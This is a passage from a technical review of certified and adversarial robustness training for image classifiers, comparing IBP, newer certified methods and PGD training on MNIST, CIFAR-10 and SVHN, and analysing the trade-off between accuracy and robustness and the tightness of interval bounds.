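| | Adversarial (PGD) | 0.59 → 0.53 | 1.34 → 1.03 | – |
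| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1.66 → 1.46 | 6.12 → 5.70 | 8.05 → 6.20 |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 0.70 → 0.57 | 3.73 → 6.17 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 29.84 → 32.51 | 45.09 → 43.90 | 49.98 → 44.01 |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 15.54 → 11.33 | 42.01 → 27.59 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.51 → 51.49 | 65.23 → 64.52 | 67.96 → 64.72 |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 20.33 → 21.29 | 75.95 → 64.07 | – |

The main pattern from 2018 held up. With IBP on CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 still lowers clean accuracy by about 19 points. Seven years of better practice reduced IBP's verified error in all four settings. On CIFAR-10, verified error fell by 5.97 points at 2/255 and 3.24 points at 8/255, but clean error rose slightly at both budgets.

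CTBENCH also supports the earlier finding by Gowal and colleagues that linear relaxations are competitive at small radii and poor at large ones. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy is 1.12 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 and 2.69 points lower at 8/255. Mao and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.6 points between runs, so the difference at 2/255 is only a little larger than that variation, while the one at 8/255 is well outside it.

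In 2018, IBP had a lower error under attack than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it has no such advantage in the later CTBENCH results. Gowal and colleagues measured a PGD error of 65.23% for IBP and 75.95% for adversarial training, and cautioned that the advantage held only for their own range of network sizes. Mądry and colleagues had reached an error of 52.96% against 20 PGD steps without restarts, compared with 60.1% for the large IBP network under the same attack. In CTBENCH, adversarial accuracy is 35.93% for PGD training, 35.48% for IBP and 42.48% for EDAC. The change is larger at 2/255, where the two methods were three points apart in 2018 and adversarial training is now ahead by 16.

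Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training can beat PGD training on adversarial accuracy at large budgets. Their evidence at 8/255 is that SABR, a certified training method, reached 36.11% adversarial accuracy and PGD training reached 35.93%, a difference of 18 images in 10,000. This is better called a tie, because SABR's certified accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.62 points.

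Their evidence on MNIST at 0.3 looks firmer, with every certified method above PGD training's adversarial accuracy of 93.83%. But in the earlier sweep, Gowal and colleagues measured an adversarial error of only 3.73% for PGD training, well below the 6.17% in CTBENCH and lower than that of any certified method in either study. This may be because Gowal and colleagues trained their network at 0.4 and attacked it with PGD alone, while Mao and colleagues trained theirs at 0.3 and used AutoAttack, which is stronger. Until someone runs AutoAttack on a PGD-trained network trained at 0.4, it's hard to say which kind of training is more robust at this budget. EDAC, even when trained at 0.3, has higher adversarial accuracy than all the certified methods.

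The certified methods differ more in certified accuracy at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, MTL-IBP certifies 64.41% of images and IBP certifies 55.99%, but at 8/255 they certify 35.41% and 35.28%. Averaged over three runs, every method except CROWN-IBP certifies between 34.89% and 35.32% at 8/255, which is too close to rank them. The newer methods keep more clean accuracy at 8/255, up to 54.28% compared with 48.51% for IBP.

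The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the 10,000 test images each of their six certified networks could certify.

| Setting | Certified by none of the six | Certified by some | Certified by all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 164 | 9,743 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 368 | 9,180 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 3,339 | 4,311 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 2,526 | 2,268 |

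At 8/255, all six networks miss the same 5,206 images, compared with about 766 if they failed independently. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image has some intrinsic difficulty. As the budget grows, more images become too difficult for every method, which would help explain why changing the method does so little at 8/255. But all six networks share an architecture and nearly all use interval bounds in training, so some of the difficulty may come from that approach rather than from the images.

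### SVHN

There is much less evidence on SVHN, where Gowal and colleagues trained and tested at only one budget, 0.01. That is about 2.55/255, close to the smaller CIFAR-10 budget of 2/255, and the results are similar to those on CIFAR-10 at that budget. Under PGD attack, the standard network misclassifies 94.14% of images. Adversarial training lowers that to 29.06% while keeping clean error at 6.18%. IBP and the method of Wong and colleagues have almost the same verified error, 37.60% and 37.96%, but IBP has the lower clean error, 14.82% against 18.10%.

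Gowal and colleagues compare IBP with two earlier results at the same budget. Wong and Kolter reached a verified error of 40.67% and a clean error of 20.38%. Dvijotham and colleagues reached a verified error of 37.56% and a clean error of 16.59%. They did not use an exact solver, so the true verified error of their network may be lower still. IBP's claim to the best verified robustness therefore doesn't extend to SVHN, although its verified error is only 0.04 points higher than theirs, or about ten images.

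The SVHN results cover only one budget, so they cannot show a trend. The 2018 sweep did not test SVHN above 0.01, and CTBENCH instead used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Given the CIFAR-10 results, a reasonable guess is that certified training on SVHN would also show a steep rise in clean error at larger budgets. But this is uncertain because house numbers are easier to classify than photographs of animals and vehicles, and the MNIST results show that the effect of a larger budget on clean error depends heavily on the images.

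## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost without a certificate?

A network from certified training resists attacks, and a verifier can prove that it does. Either property could be responsible for its lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training is designed only to produce resistance, so comparing an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and a certified one gives a rough estimate of how much each property lowers clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained all three kinds with the same seven-layer architecture. In the table, MTL-IBP represents certified training because it had the highest clean accuracy, or tied for it, among their certified methods in every row.

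| Setting | Standard, clean % | PGD training, clean % | MTL-IBP, clean % | Points lost with adversarial training | Further points lost with certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 99.18 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.74 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 78.82 | 2.60 | 9.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 54.28 | 12.56 | 24.43 |

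On MNIST, adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy. The loss at 0.3 is seven images in 10,000, and the EDAC network, trained with the newer adversarial method, scored 99.51%, one more correct image than standard training. On CIFAR-10, the loss from adversarial training grows faster than the additional loss from certified training, rising from about a fifth of the total loss at 2/255 to a third at 8/255.

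CTBENCH does not include SVHN, but *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports results for networks trained on it for a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 95.85% with standard training to 91.68% with adversarial training. This loss of 4.2 points is much smaller than the loss on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

The split has a serious limitation because the PGD network isn't very robust. At 8/255 it keeps only 35.93% accuracy under attack, and the 12.6-point loss of clean accuracy corresponds only to that level of robustness. A network that withstood attacks on 80% of the images might lose more. MTL-IBP loses a further 24.4 points and keeps 36.02% under attack, so the additional loss brings a proof but no measurable extra resistance. At 2/255 MTL-IBP is less accurate than PGD training both on clean images and under attack, where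 it keeps 67.69% compared with 72.41%.

### Clean error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write a network's robust error as a sum:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of a point it labels differently. In the CTBENCH results at 8/255, the PGD and MTL-IBP networks are equally robust but fail differently. The PGD network has a clean error of 21.29% and a boundary error of at least 42.78%, while MTL-IBP has 45.72% and at least 18.26%, so the two errors add up to about 64% for each network. Certified training moved the decision boundary away from many images, but it also made the network mislabel almost as many others.

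Zhang and colleagues turned the sum into a training method, TRADES. It minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus 1/λ times the largest difference an attack can find between the network's output on the clean image and its output elsewhere in the ball. The correct label appears only in the first term. Raising the weight 1/λ puts more emphasis on robustness at the same budget, so training with different weights gives a curve of clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

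| Weight 1/λ | MNIST at 0.1, clean / PGD accuracy, % | CIFAR-10 at 0.031, clean / PGD accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 / 91.09 | 91.31 / 26.53 |
| 1 | 99.28 / 94.75 | 87.01 / 44.68 |
| 2 | 99.29 / 95.45 | 85.22 / 48.22 |
| 5 | 99.16 / 95.65 | 81.72 / 50.64 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 2.4. The clean accuracy lost to robustness at 8/255 therefore depends on the weight, even for one method and one architecture.

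The sum is an identity that allows both terms to be zero, so it doesn't prove that a trade-off must exist. Whether both can be zero depends on the data, and Zhang and colleagues give an example where they can't. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε and label them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of the other class. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

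### The case that some cost is inherent

The stripes are an extreme case because the classes touch everywhere. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy in a more natural setting, and no amount of training data removes it.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d = 10,000 weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

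An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The attack can't flip the sign of x₁, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, however it combines the features, has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ here. The limit arises because the classifier cannot distinguish two cases in which x₁ and the weak features disagree. In 5% of clean examples, x₁ points to the wrong class and the weak features to the right one. In 95% of attacked examples, the reverse is true. To reach 99% clean accuracy, the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the clean disagreements. It then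 follows x₁ in at most a fifth of the attacked ones, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy, and 95% at 95% clean accuracy.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) exactly solves a related problem with a gentler trade-off. Both classes are normally distributed, with means of opposite sign. If the features are independent with unit variance, an attacker with budget ε can cancel up to ε of each feature's mean, so features with means no larger than ε become useless and the best classifier changes with the budget. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and a hundred have mean 0.1. The best classifier for clean data uses all of them and is right 92.1% of the time, or 73.8% under attack at ε = 0.1. The best robust classifier ignores the hundred weak features and scores 84.1% on clean data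 and 81.6% under attack, so it loses eight points of clean accuracy and gains about eight under attack.

Photographs contain weak but useful features. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512 of the 3,072 components, about 2% of the variance remained, but a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, accuracy was still 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. A small perturbation can erase these weak features, so a robust network cannot rely on them.

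The 16 highest-variance components account for about 72% of the variance, but a standard network trained on them alone reached only about 43% test accuracy. When Prach and Lampert removed only components 17 to 512, standard training reached 86% test accuracy and robust training 35%. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length rather than by the largest pixel change, so these numbers don't carry over directly to the ℓ∞ ball. The experiment also doesn't establish whether other, more robust features could have given the same accuracy.

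### At what budget do the classes collide?

A more direct test of whether robustness must reduce accuracy is to check whether the balls around images of different classes overlap. If two such balls overlap, an attacker can turn both images into the same image, and any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues use this to bound the robust error of every possible classifier. They take k images from each of two classes, link each pair whose balls overlap, and find m, the largest number of links that can be chosen without using any image twice. Each chosen link forces at least one error, so the robust error on these images is at least m/(2k). They also prove that some classifier achieves this minimum.

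The bound was almost useless for ℓ∞ perturbations. On 2,000 MNIST threes and 2,000 sevens, it stayed at almost exactly zero until the budget reached 0.5, where an attacker can make every image the same grey. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this kind of bound to more than two classes and to training losses such as cross-entropy.

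Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes. Two balls of radius ε can overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart, so balls around images of different classes first meet when the perturbation budget ε reaches half the smallest of these distances.

| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test image to a training image of another class | First collision between training images | Largest usual budget |
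|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |

The SVHN figure for training images excludes three of the 73,257 images: two copies of one image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. On CIFAR-10, the classes stay separated until the budget is more than three times the usual maximum. MNIST has a smaller margin than Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests, because they compare its distances with a budget of 0.1. At 0.4, the largest budget in the 2018 sweep, the balls around at least one pair of training digits from different classes overlap.

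Yang and colleagues use the separation to prove that a perfect classifier exists. If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can give each point the class of its nearest image. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by up to r changes each distance by at most r, so it stays within r of its own class and at least r from the others. Its label is therefore constant throughout the ball of radius r around it, apart from possible ties at the very edge. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic and that current training methods cause it.

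The proof is sound, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. It requires the whole of each class, including images that nobody has photographed yet. For a finite dataset, it shows only that someone who already knew the correct labels could put them in a robust lookup table. Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the full distribution, but they argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

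A sample from the construction by Tsipras and colleagues can look well separated even though its classes overlap. Yang and colleagues object that real image datasets don't have this overlap, and that the construction's bound needs a budget as large as the distance between the class means. But if we drew 50,000 examples from it with the numbers used above and measured their separation in the same way, the largest difference across the 10,000 noisy features would almost certainly exceed 4 for every pair. Balls of radius ε = 0.06 around two examples overlap only if the examples are less than 0.12 apart, so the sample would pass the separation test by a factor of more than 30. The bound of Bhagoji and colleagues would be zero, although no classifier for this distribution can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust. In high dimensions, wide gaps between sampled images are nearly inevitable,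 so they are weak evidence about the underlying classes.

### Bayes error and ambiguous labels

Some images are ambiguous. An unclear photograph might show a cat or the back of a dog, so even a perfect classifier would sometimes get it wrong. The lowest achievable error is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness raises this error, because each image's label must in effect apply to the whole ball of perturbations around it. They model this by blurring each class's probability distribution over a box of radius ε, which can only increase the overlap between classes. On two artificial datasets with two features each, blurring at ε = 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on one and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the other.

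By one calculation, no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. If that is right, certified training has almost reached its limit there, since MTL-IBP certifies 64.41% in CTBENCH. The limit falls as the budget grows on all four datasets tested, so by this account some loss of accuracy is unavoidable at any positive budget.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure. The CTBENCH networks from PGD training and EDAC keep about 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, five points above the supposed ceiling. Both figures can be right only if the attacks missed adversarial examples on at least 490 or so of the 10,000 test images. The calculation also depends on an estimate of the true distribution of photographs, which is unknown. Zhang and Sun estimate it by placing a smooth bump of probability on each known image and adding the bumps together. In 3,072 dimensions,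 the overlap between classes then depends heavily on the shape and width of the bumps. The images themselves are at least 0.212 apart, while balls of radius 2/255 around two images overlap only if the images are less than 0.016 apart.

According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they re-annotated. Most of that uncertainty must be slight, though, because a large network trained in the standard way by Zhang, Xing and colleagues agreed with the official labels on 95.29% of test images. Ambiguity can therefore hardly explain more than about five points of clean error. It could explain more of the robust error if many clearly labelled images lie within ε of ambiguous ones, but nobody has shown that they do at these budgets.

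### A robust classifier may exist and be out of reach

Even if the classes are truly separate, it can be impossible to learn a robust classifier from a limited number of examples, as Prach and Lampert showed with a constructed problem. Each input has d − 1 strong features, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. One last feature equals the label times a tiny number. A standard classifier can use the last feature alone and always be right. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier must learn the arbitrary rule, which has no pattern to infer from examples.

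With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction uses 22 strong features, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and on the rest a robust learner can do no better than chance, so its expected robust accuracy is below 51%. Yet a perfectly robust classifier exists, and inputs of different classes always differ by 2 in some feature, so the problem easily meets the condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem.

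Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data always makes it possible to learn a robust classifier when one exists, but the guarantee is of no practical use. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the number of training images it requires has about 3,700 digits. Real photographs have far more structure than an arbitrary rule, so the true number must be much smaller.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes a related objection to the separation argument. Even if no image of another class lies within 0.2 of a photograph, its nearest neighbour may still belong to another class. The paper calls this misalignment, and when it happens, labelling by distance to the training images gives the wrong answer even without an attack. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof avoids this only because it uses distance to the whole of each class, not just to the training images.

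Their measurements fit the view that learning from limited data is the main obstacle. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, their adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on the training images, with 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, these figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%.

This also counts against the idea that networks lack the capacity to be robust. Prach and Lampert tested that idea with networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. Such a network could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly with certified robustness, even against perturbations of Euclidean length 1. One of their architectures reached 93.2% clean accuracy when trained with one loss, and 61.7% certified accuracy at length 36/255 when trained with another. They accept that larger datasets would need larger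 networks, so capacity could become the limiting factor later.

### What better training, more data and larger networks add

If robust training lowers clean accuracy partly because the network generalises poorly, then methods that improve generalisation should raise both clean and adversarial accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. On SVHN, with TRADES at a perturbation budget of 0.031, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy, so the gap between standard and robust training shrank to about 2.6 points, and at least some of the loss measured on SVHN was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network's accuracy under attack rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, while its clean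 accuracy hardly changed, from 84.46% to 84.69%.

A larger network can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. At a weight of 1, TRADES reached 87.01% clean and 44.68% PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, and 88.64% and 49.14% with a much wider 34-layer one. At a weight of 6, the larger network reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% PGD accuracy. These figures are from 2019 and use PGD rather than AutoAttack.

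Extra data seems to matter more than extra computation. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using the same total computation for each, and found that doubling the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. More computation on the same data helped much less. At that rate, raising their certified accuracy from 61.7% to 90% would take nearly six doublings, or about 2.5 million images, and probably more because the curve flattens near the top. Several groups have used diffusion models to generate extra images in the style of the training set and have reported higher robust accuracy. When Prach and Lampert trained with additional data, the trend continued to larger sizes.

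More training data doesn't necessarily close the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when examples were few, but standard training overtook it as the training set grew. Extra examples also help the standard network, which can use weak features that a robust network has to ignore.

In a 2024 scaling study cited by Prach and Lampert, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations with the techniques of the time would take far more computation than training a large language model did then.

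## Why does certified training lose more clean accuracy at large budgets?

On CIFAR-10, the most accurate certified method in CTBENCH loses about 10 more points of clean accuracy than adversarial training at a budget of 2/255, and about 24 more at 8/255. The best-developed explanation is that interval bound propagation (IBP) overestimates how far a perturbation can move the output. The overestimate grows with the budget, and training can remove it only by restricting the weights.

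### The training loss and its schedule

Written out, the weighted loss that Gowal and colleagues minimise is

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y),

where ℓ is cross-entropy, y is the correct class, z is the list of logits for the unmodified image, and ẑ(ε) is the list of worst-case logits from IBP. The second term grows with ε, so the slow increase in ε gives the weights time to adapt. The slow reduction of κ gave Gowal and colleagues networks with higher clean accuracy. In CTBENCH, ε rises over the first 20 of 70 passes through the MNIST training set and then stays at the training radius.

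In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues chose training settings to maximise certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary. They tried weights of 0.7 to 1 on the worst-case loss. Plain IBP did best with a weight of 1 (κ = 0) in all four MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings. Several newer methods did best with 0.7 or 0.9 at the two smaller budgets, but every method did best with 1 at MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255. With a weight of 1, the loss has no separate term for clean images, which matter only because the worst-case loss under IBP can never be lower than the clean loss. Part of the clean accuracy lost at large budgets therefore reflects the decision to prioritise certified accuracy.

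IBP's bounds are very loose at the start of training and nearly exact by the end. Gowal and colleagues observed this in a small network with three hidden layers, trained on 13 points in a plane. They densely sampled the network's outputs for inputs around one point and found that IBP's output box fitted those outputs more closely as training went on. On their trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP's verified error was only 0.48 percentage points above the exact solver's. The rules of interval arithmetic don't change during training, so the weights must have changed to make the bounds tighter.

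### When are interval bounds exact?

A two-layer network without ReLUs, f(x) = W₂W₁x, shows how IBP's bounds can become loose. The two layers amount to a single matrix, W₂W₁, so if each input can change by up to the budget, the smallest box that contains every output has radius |W₂W₁|ε, where ε is a vector whose entries all equal the budget. IBP takes absolute values one layer at a time and gets a radius of |W₂||W₁|ε. In their study of interval bounds, Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as the first radius divided by the second, so it is 1 when IBP finds the smallest box and near 0 when its bounds are too loose to be useful.

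Take

W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W₂ = [1, 1].

The hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum, 2x₁. The product W₂W₁ is [2, 0], so the true radius is 2ε. The product of the absolute values is [2, 2], so IBP's radius is 4ε and the tightness is 0.5. The two x₂ terms cancel in the sum, but IBP adds their sizes as if both terms could rise at once.

Changing the −1 in W₁ to 0 gives W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, 0]]. Both products become [2, 1], both radii are 3ε, and the tightness is 1. But the network now computes 2x₁ + x₂ instead of 2x₁, so its output depends on x₂, which had no effect before.

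Suppose the output is the margin m. The change raises IBP's lower bound from m − 4ε to m − 3ε, but it lowers the true worst case from m − 2ε to m − 3ε. If the clean margins are equal, the IBP loss is therefore lower for the less robust network, because its robustness is easier to prove. The bound improves by ε. At ε = 0.01, a slightly better fit to the clean images can outweigh this improvement, but at ε = 0.3, the original network needs a clean margin 0.3 higher to achieve the same loss.

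Making all the weights smaller shrinks the IBP radius and the margin by the same factor, so IBP certifies the same images as before. To certify more images, the network needs a larger ratio of margin to radius, and one way to get it is to avoid cancellation.

### The sign condition

In a two-layer linear network, each input is connected to each output by one path through each hidden neuron, and the product of the path's two weights measures its effect. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every input box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have effects of opposite sign. The first network above doesn't meet this condition because x₂ reaches the output through one path with effect +1 and another with effect −1.

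If no weight is zero, the rule restricts the signs of the entries in the combined matrix W₂W₁. The four entries where any two rows cross any two columns must have a positive product, so three of their signs determine the fourth. Such a network therefore can't have exact bounds and also compute x₁ + x₂ at one output and x₁ − x₂ at another. With d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

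The sign condition assumes that no weight is zero, so a network can avoid it by using zero weights. For example, the weights W₁ = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] and W₂ = [1, 1] compute the original function, 2x₁, with exact bounds. A network can also compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with exact bounds if each output has its own hidden neuron. But the outputs then share fewer hidden neurons, so the network needs more of them to compute the same functions. This would fit with the nearly empty first-layer filters that Gowal and colleagues found after IBP training, and with the large networks that IBP needs.

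### Width, depth and the start of training

Before training, the weights are random and almost all the paths conflict. A sum of n terms with random signs grows roughly as √n, because most terms cancel, but the sum of their absolute values grows as n. For a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons and normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues derive a tightness of about √(π/(2n)), measured as the ratio of the average radii. With 500 hidden neurons that is 0.056, so IBP's box is about 18 times as wide as it needs to be.

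Depth makes this much worse, because the factors for successive pairs of layers multiply. Six linear layers of width 500 have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so IBP's box is more than 5,000 times too wide. ReLUs help a little, raising the starting tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of about √2. Rescaling the initial weights doesn't change tightness, since it affects both boxes equally. With bounds this loose, the worst-case logits at the full budget carry almost no information about the image, which is a good reason to start training from ε = 0.

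After training, a narrow layer causes a different problem. Suppose the data vary in only k directions within a space of many more dimensions. A layer of k neurons can then compress each input and the next layer can restore it perfectly, but the box around the inputs gets wider. For k = 100 directions chosen at random in a very large space, the smallest box around the restored inputs is about 8 times as wide as the original box, and IBP's box is about 64 times as wide. A layer as wide as the input can copy each value, which keeps the box unchanged.

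Mao and colleagues tested the effect of network size on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by measuring how many training images IBP could certify. Certified accuracy rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell. It kept rising with width, up to 16 times the standard width, though by smaller and smaller amounts. On test images, a network two or four times as wide had higher certified accuracy in eight of nine comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only by 0.09 to 1.16 points. The exception was IBP at 8/255, where doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98% and raised clean accuracy from 47.35% to 47.83%. Extra width on this scale recovers very little of the clean accuracy lost at that budget.

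Widening helps more when the starting network is much smaller. In a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at a budget of 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89% and clean accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31%. Tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803, which would be expected if the wider network needs less restriction.

### Can enough width make IBP training succeed at any radius?

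Theorists have proved that a sufficiently wide network reaches zero training error under ordinary training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove a similar result for IBP, but only when ε is small enough. Their network has two layers and separates two classes, and training changes only the first layer, in infinitely small steps. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability IBP ends up certifying every training image. Certified accuracy on the training set then equals the network's true robust accuracy.

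The permitted radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 n³), where d is the number of input values and n is the number of training images. With 784 pixels and 10,000 images, d^2.5 n³ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, so the guarantee does not apply to any radius used in practice.

Widening the network can't remove the limit. In a wider network each weight has to move less, and the amount of initial loss that training can provably eliminate grows as the square root of the width. But a wider network also starts with looser bounds, and the part of the initial IBP loss that comes from ε grows at the same rate. If ε is too large, this part exceeds the amount that training can provably eliminate at any width.

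This is a limit on what the proof can guarantee, and training may still succeed beyond it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested this on MNIST images of twos and fives. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, and at larger radii it was close to 50%, no better than guessing. However, they held ε fixed from the start. Gowal and colleagues, who increased ε gradually and used a deeper convolutional network, trained on all ten digits at ε = 0.4 and got a clean test error of 1.66%. The failure at 0.04 therefore reflects that network and the missing schedule more than a limit of IBP on MNIST.

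### Tightness in trained networks

The smallest output box of a ReLU network takes too much computation to find, so Mao and colleagues fix each neuron as on or off, according to its state for the unmodified image, and compare how fast the two boxes start to grow as ε increases from zero. This ignores unstable neurons. On a small MNIST network, the result was within about 0.5% of the exact tightness for budgets up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1. The errors they report on CIFAR-10 are also small, but the largest budget they mention there is 0.01, about a third of 8/255.

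They also prove, for linear networks, that reducing the part of the loss due to ε tends to raise tightness. The proof assumes that tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, and that a change in the weights has a much smaller relative effect on the true box than on IBP's. These assumptions are strong, so the experiments are better evidence.

Mao and colleagues trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0.00001 to 0.05. The tightness of the bounds rose with the budget until it reached 0.98 when they trained with IBP or with SABR, which applies IBP to a smaller box inside the ball. It hardly changed with PGD training. In these small networks, the methods that raised tightness lowered both clean and certified accuracy up to a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255). From 0.01 (about 2.6/255) upwards, they still lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy.

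A second comparison used a four-layer network and included COLT, which trains without interval bounds, and IBP-R, which adds a weak interval term to adversarial training. The clean and certified accuracies for both methods come from earlier papers.

| Method | Tightness at 2/255 | Clean / certified at 2/255, % | Tightness at 8/255 | Clean / certified at 8/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
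| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

At both budgets, the methods with higher tightness have lower clean accuracy, and Mao and colleagues conclude that tightness reduces accuracy. At 2/255, the added tightness does not improve certified accuracy either, since IBP is tighter than IBP-R but its certified accuracy is 10.7 points lower. At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy is 3.1 points higher.

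But the table also shows that tightness can't explain the whole loss. At 8/255, COLT and IBP-R are already about 18 points below PGD in clean accuracy, although their tightness is only 0.057 and 0.124. SABR's tightness is much higher, at 0.950, but its clean accuracy is only about 3 points lower than theirs. So most of SABR's loss relative to PGD also occurs in networks with loose interval bounds. Those networks still have to satisfy some other verifier, which evidently lowers clean accuracy too.

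IBP's own figures support the same conclusion. Between the two budgets its tightness rises only from 0.803 to 0.977, yet its clean accuracy falls by 21 points. Even when IBP's radius nearly equals the true radius, the network is robust only if the true radius is smaller than the margin, and the true radius grows with ε. The network therefore has to become less sensitive to every input, using only weights with few conflicting paths. PGD training, which doesn't need this restriction on the weights, loses 12 points over the same range.

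### Why small budgets need less restriction

CTBENCH measures tightness for more methods. At MNIST 0.1 and CIFAR-10 2/255, certified methods with higher certified accuracy always have lower tightness, and the best networks have a tightness close to 0. At MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255, this relationship does not hold. All the networks are much tighter, and networks of similar tightness can differ considerably in certified accuracy.

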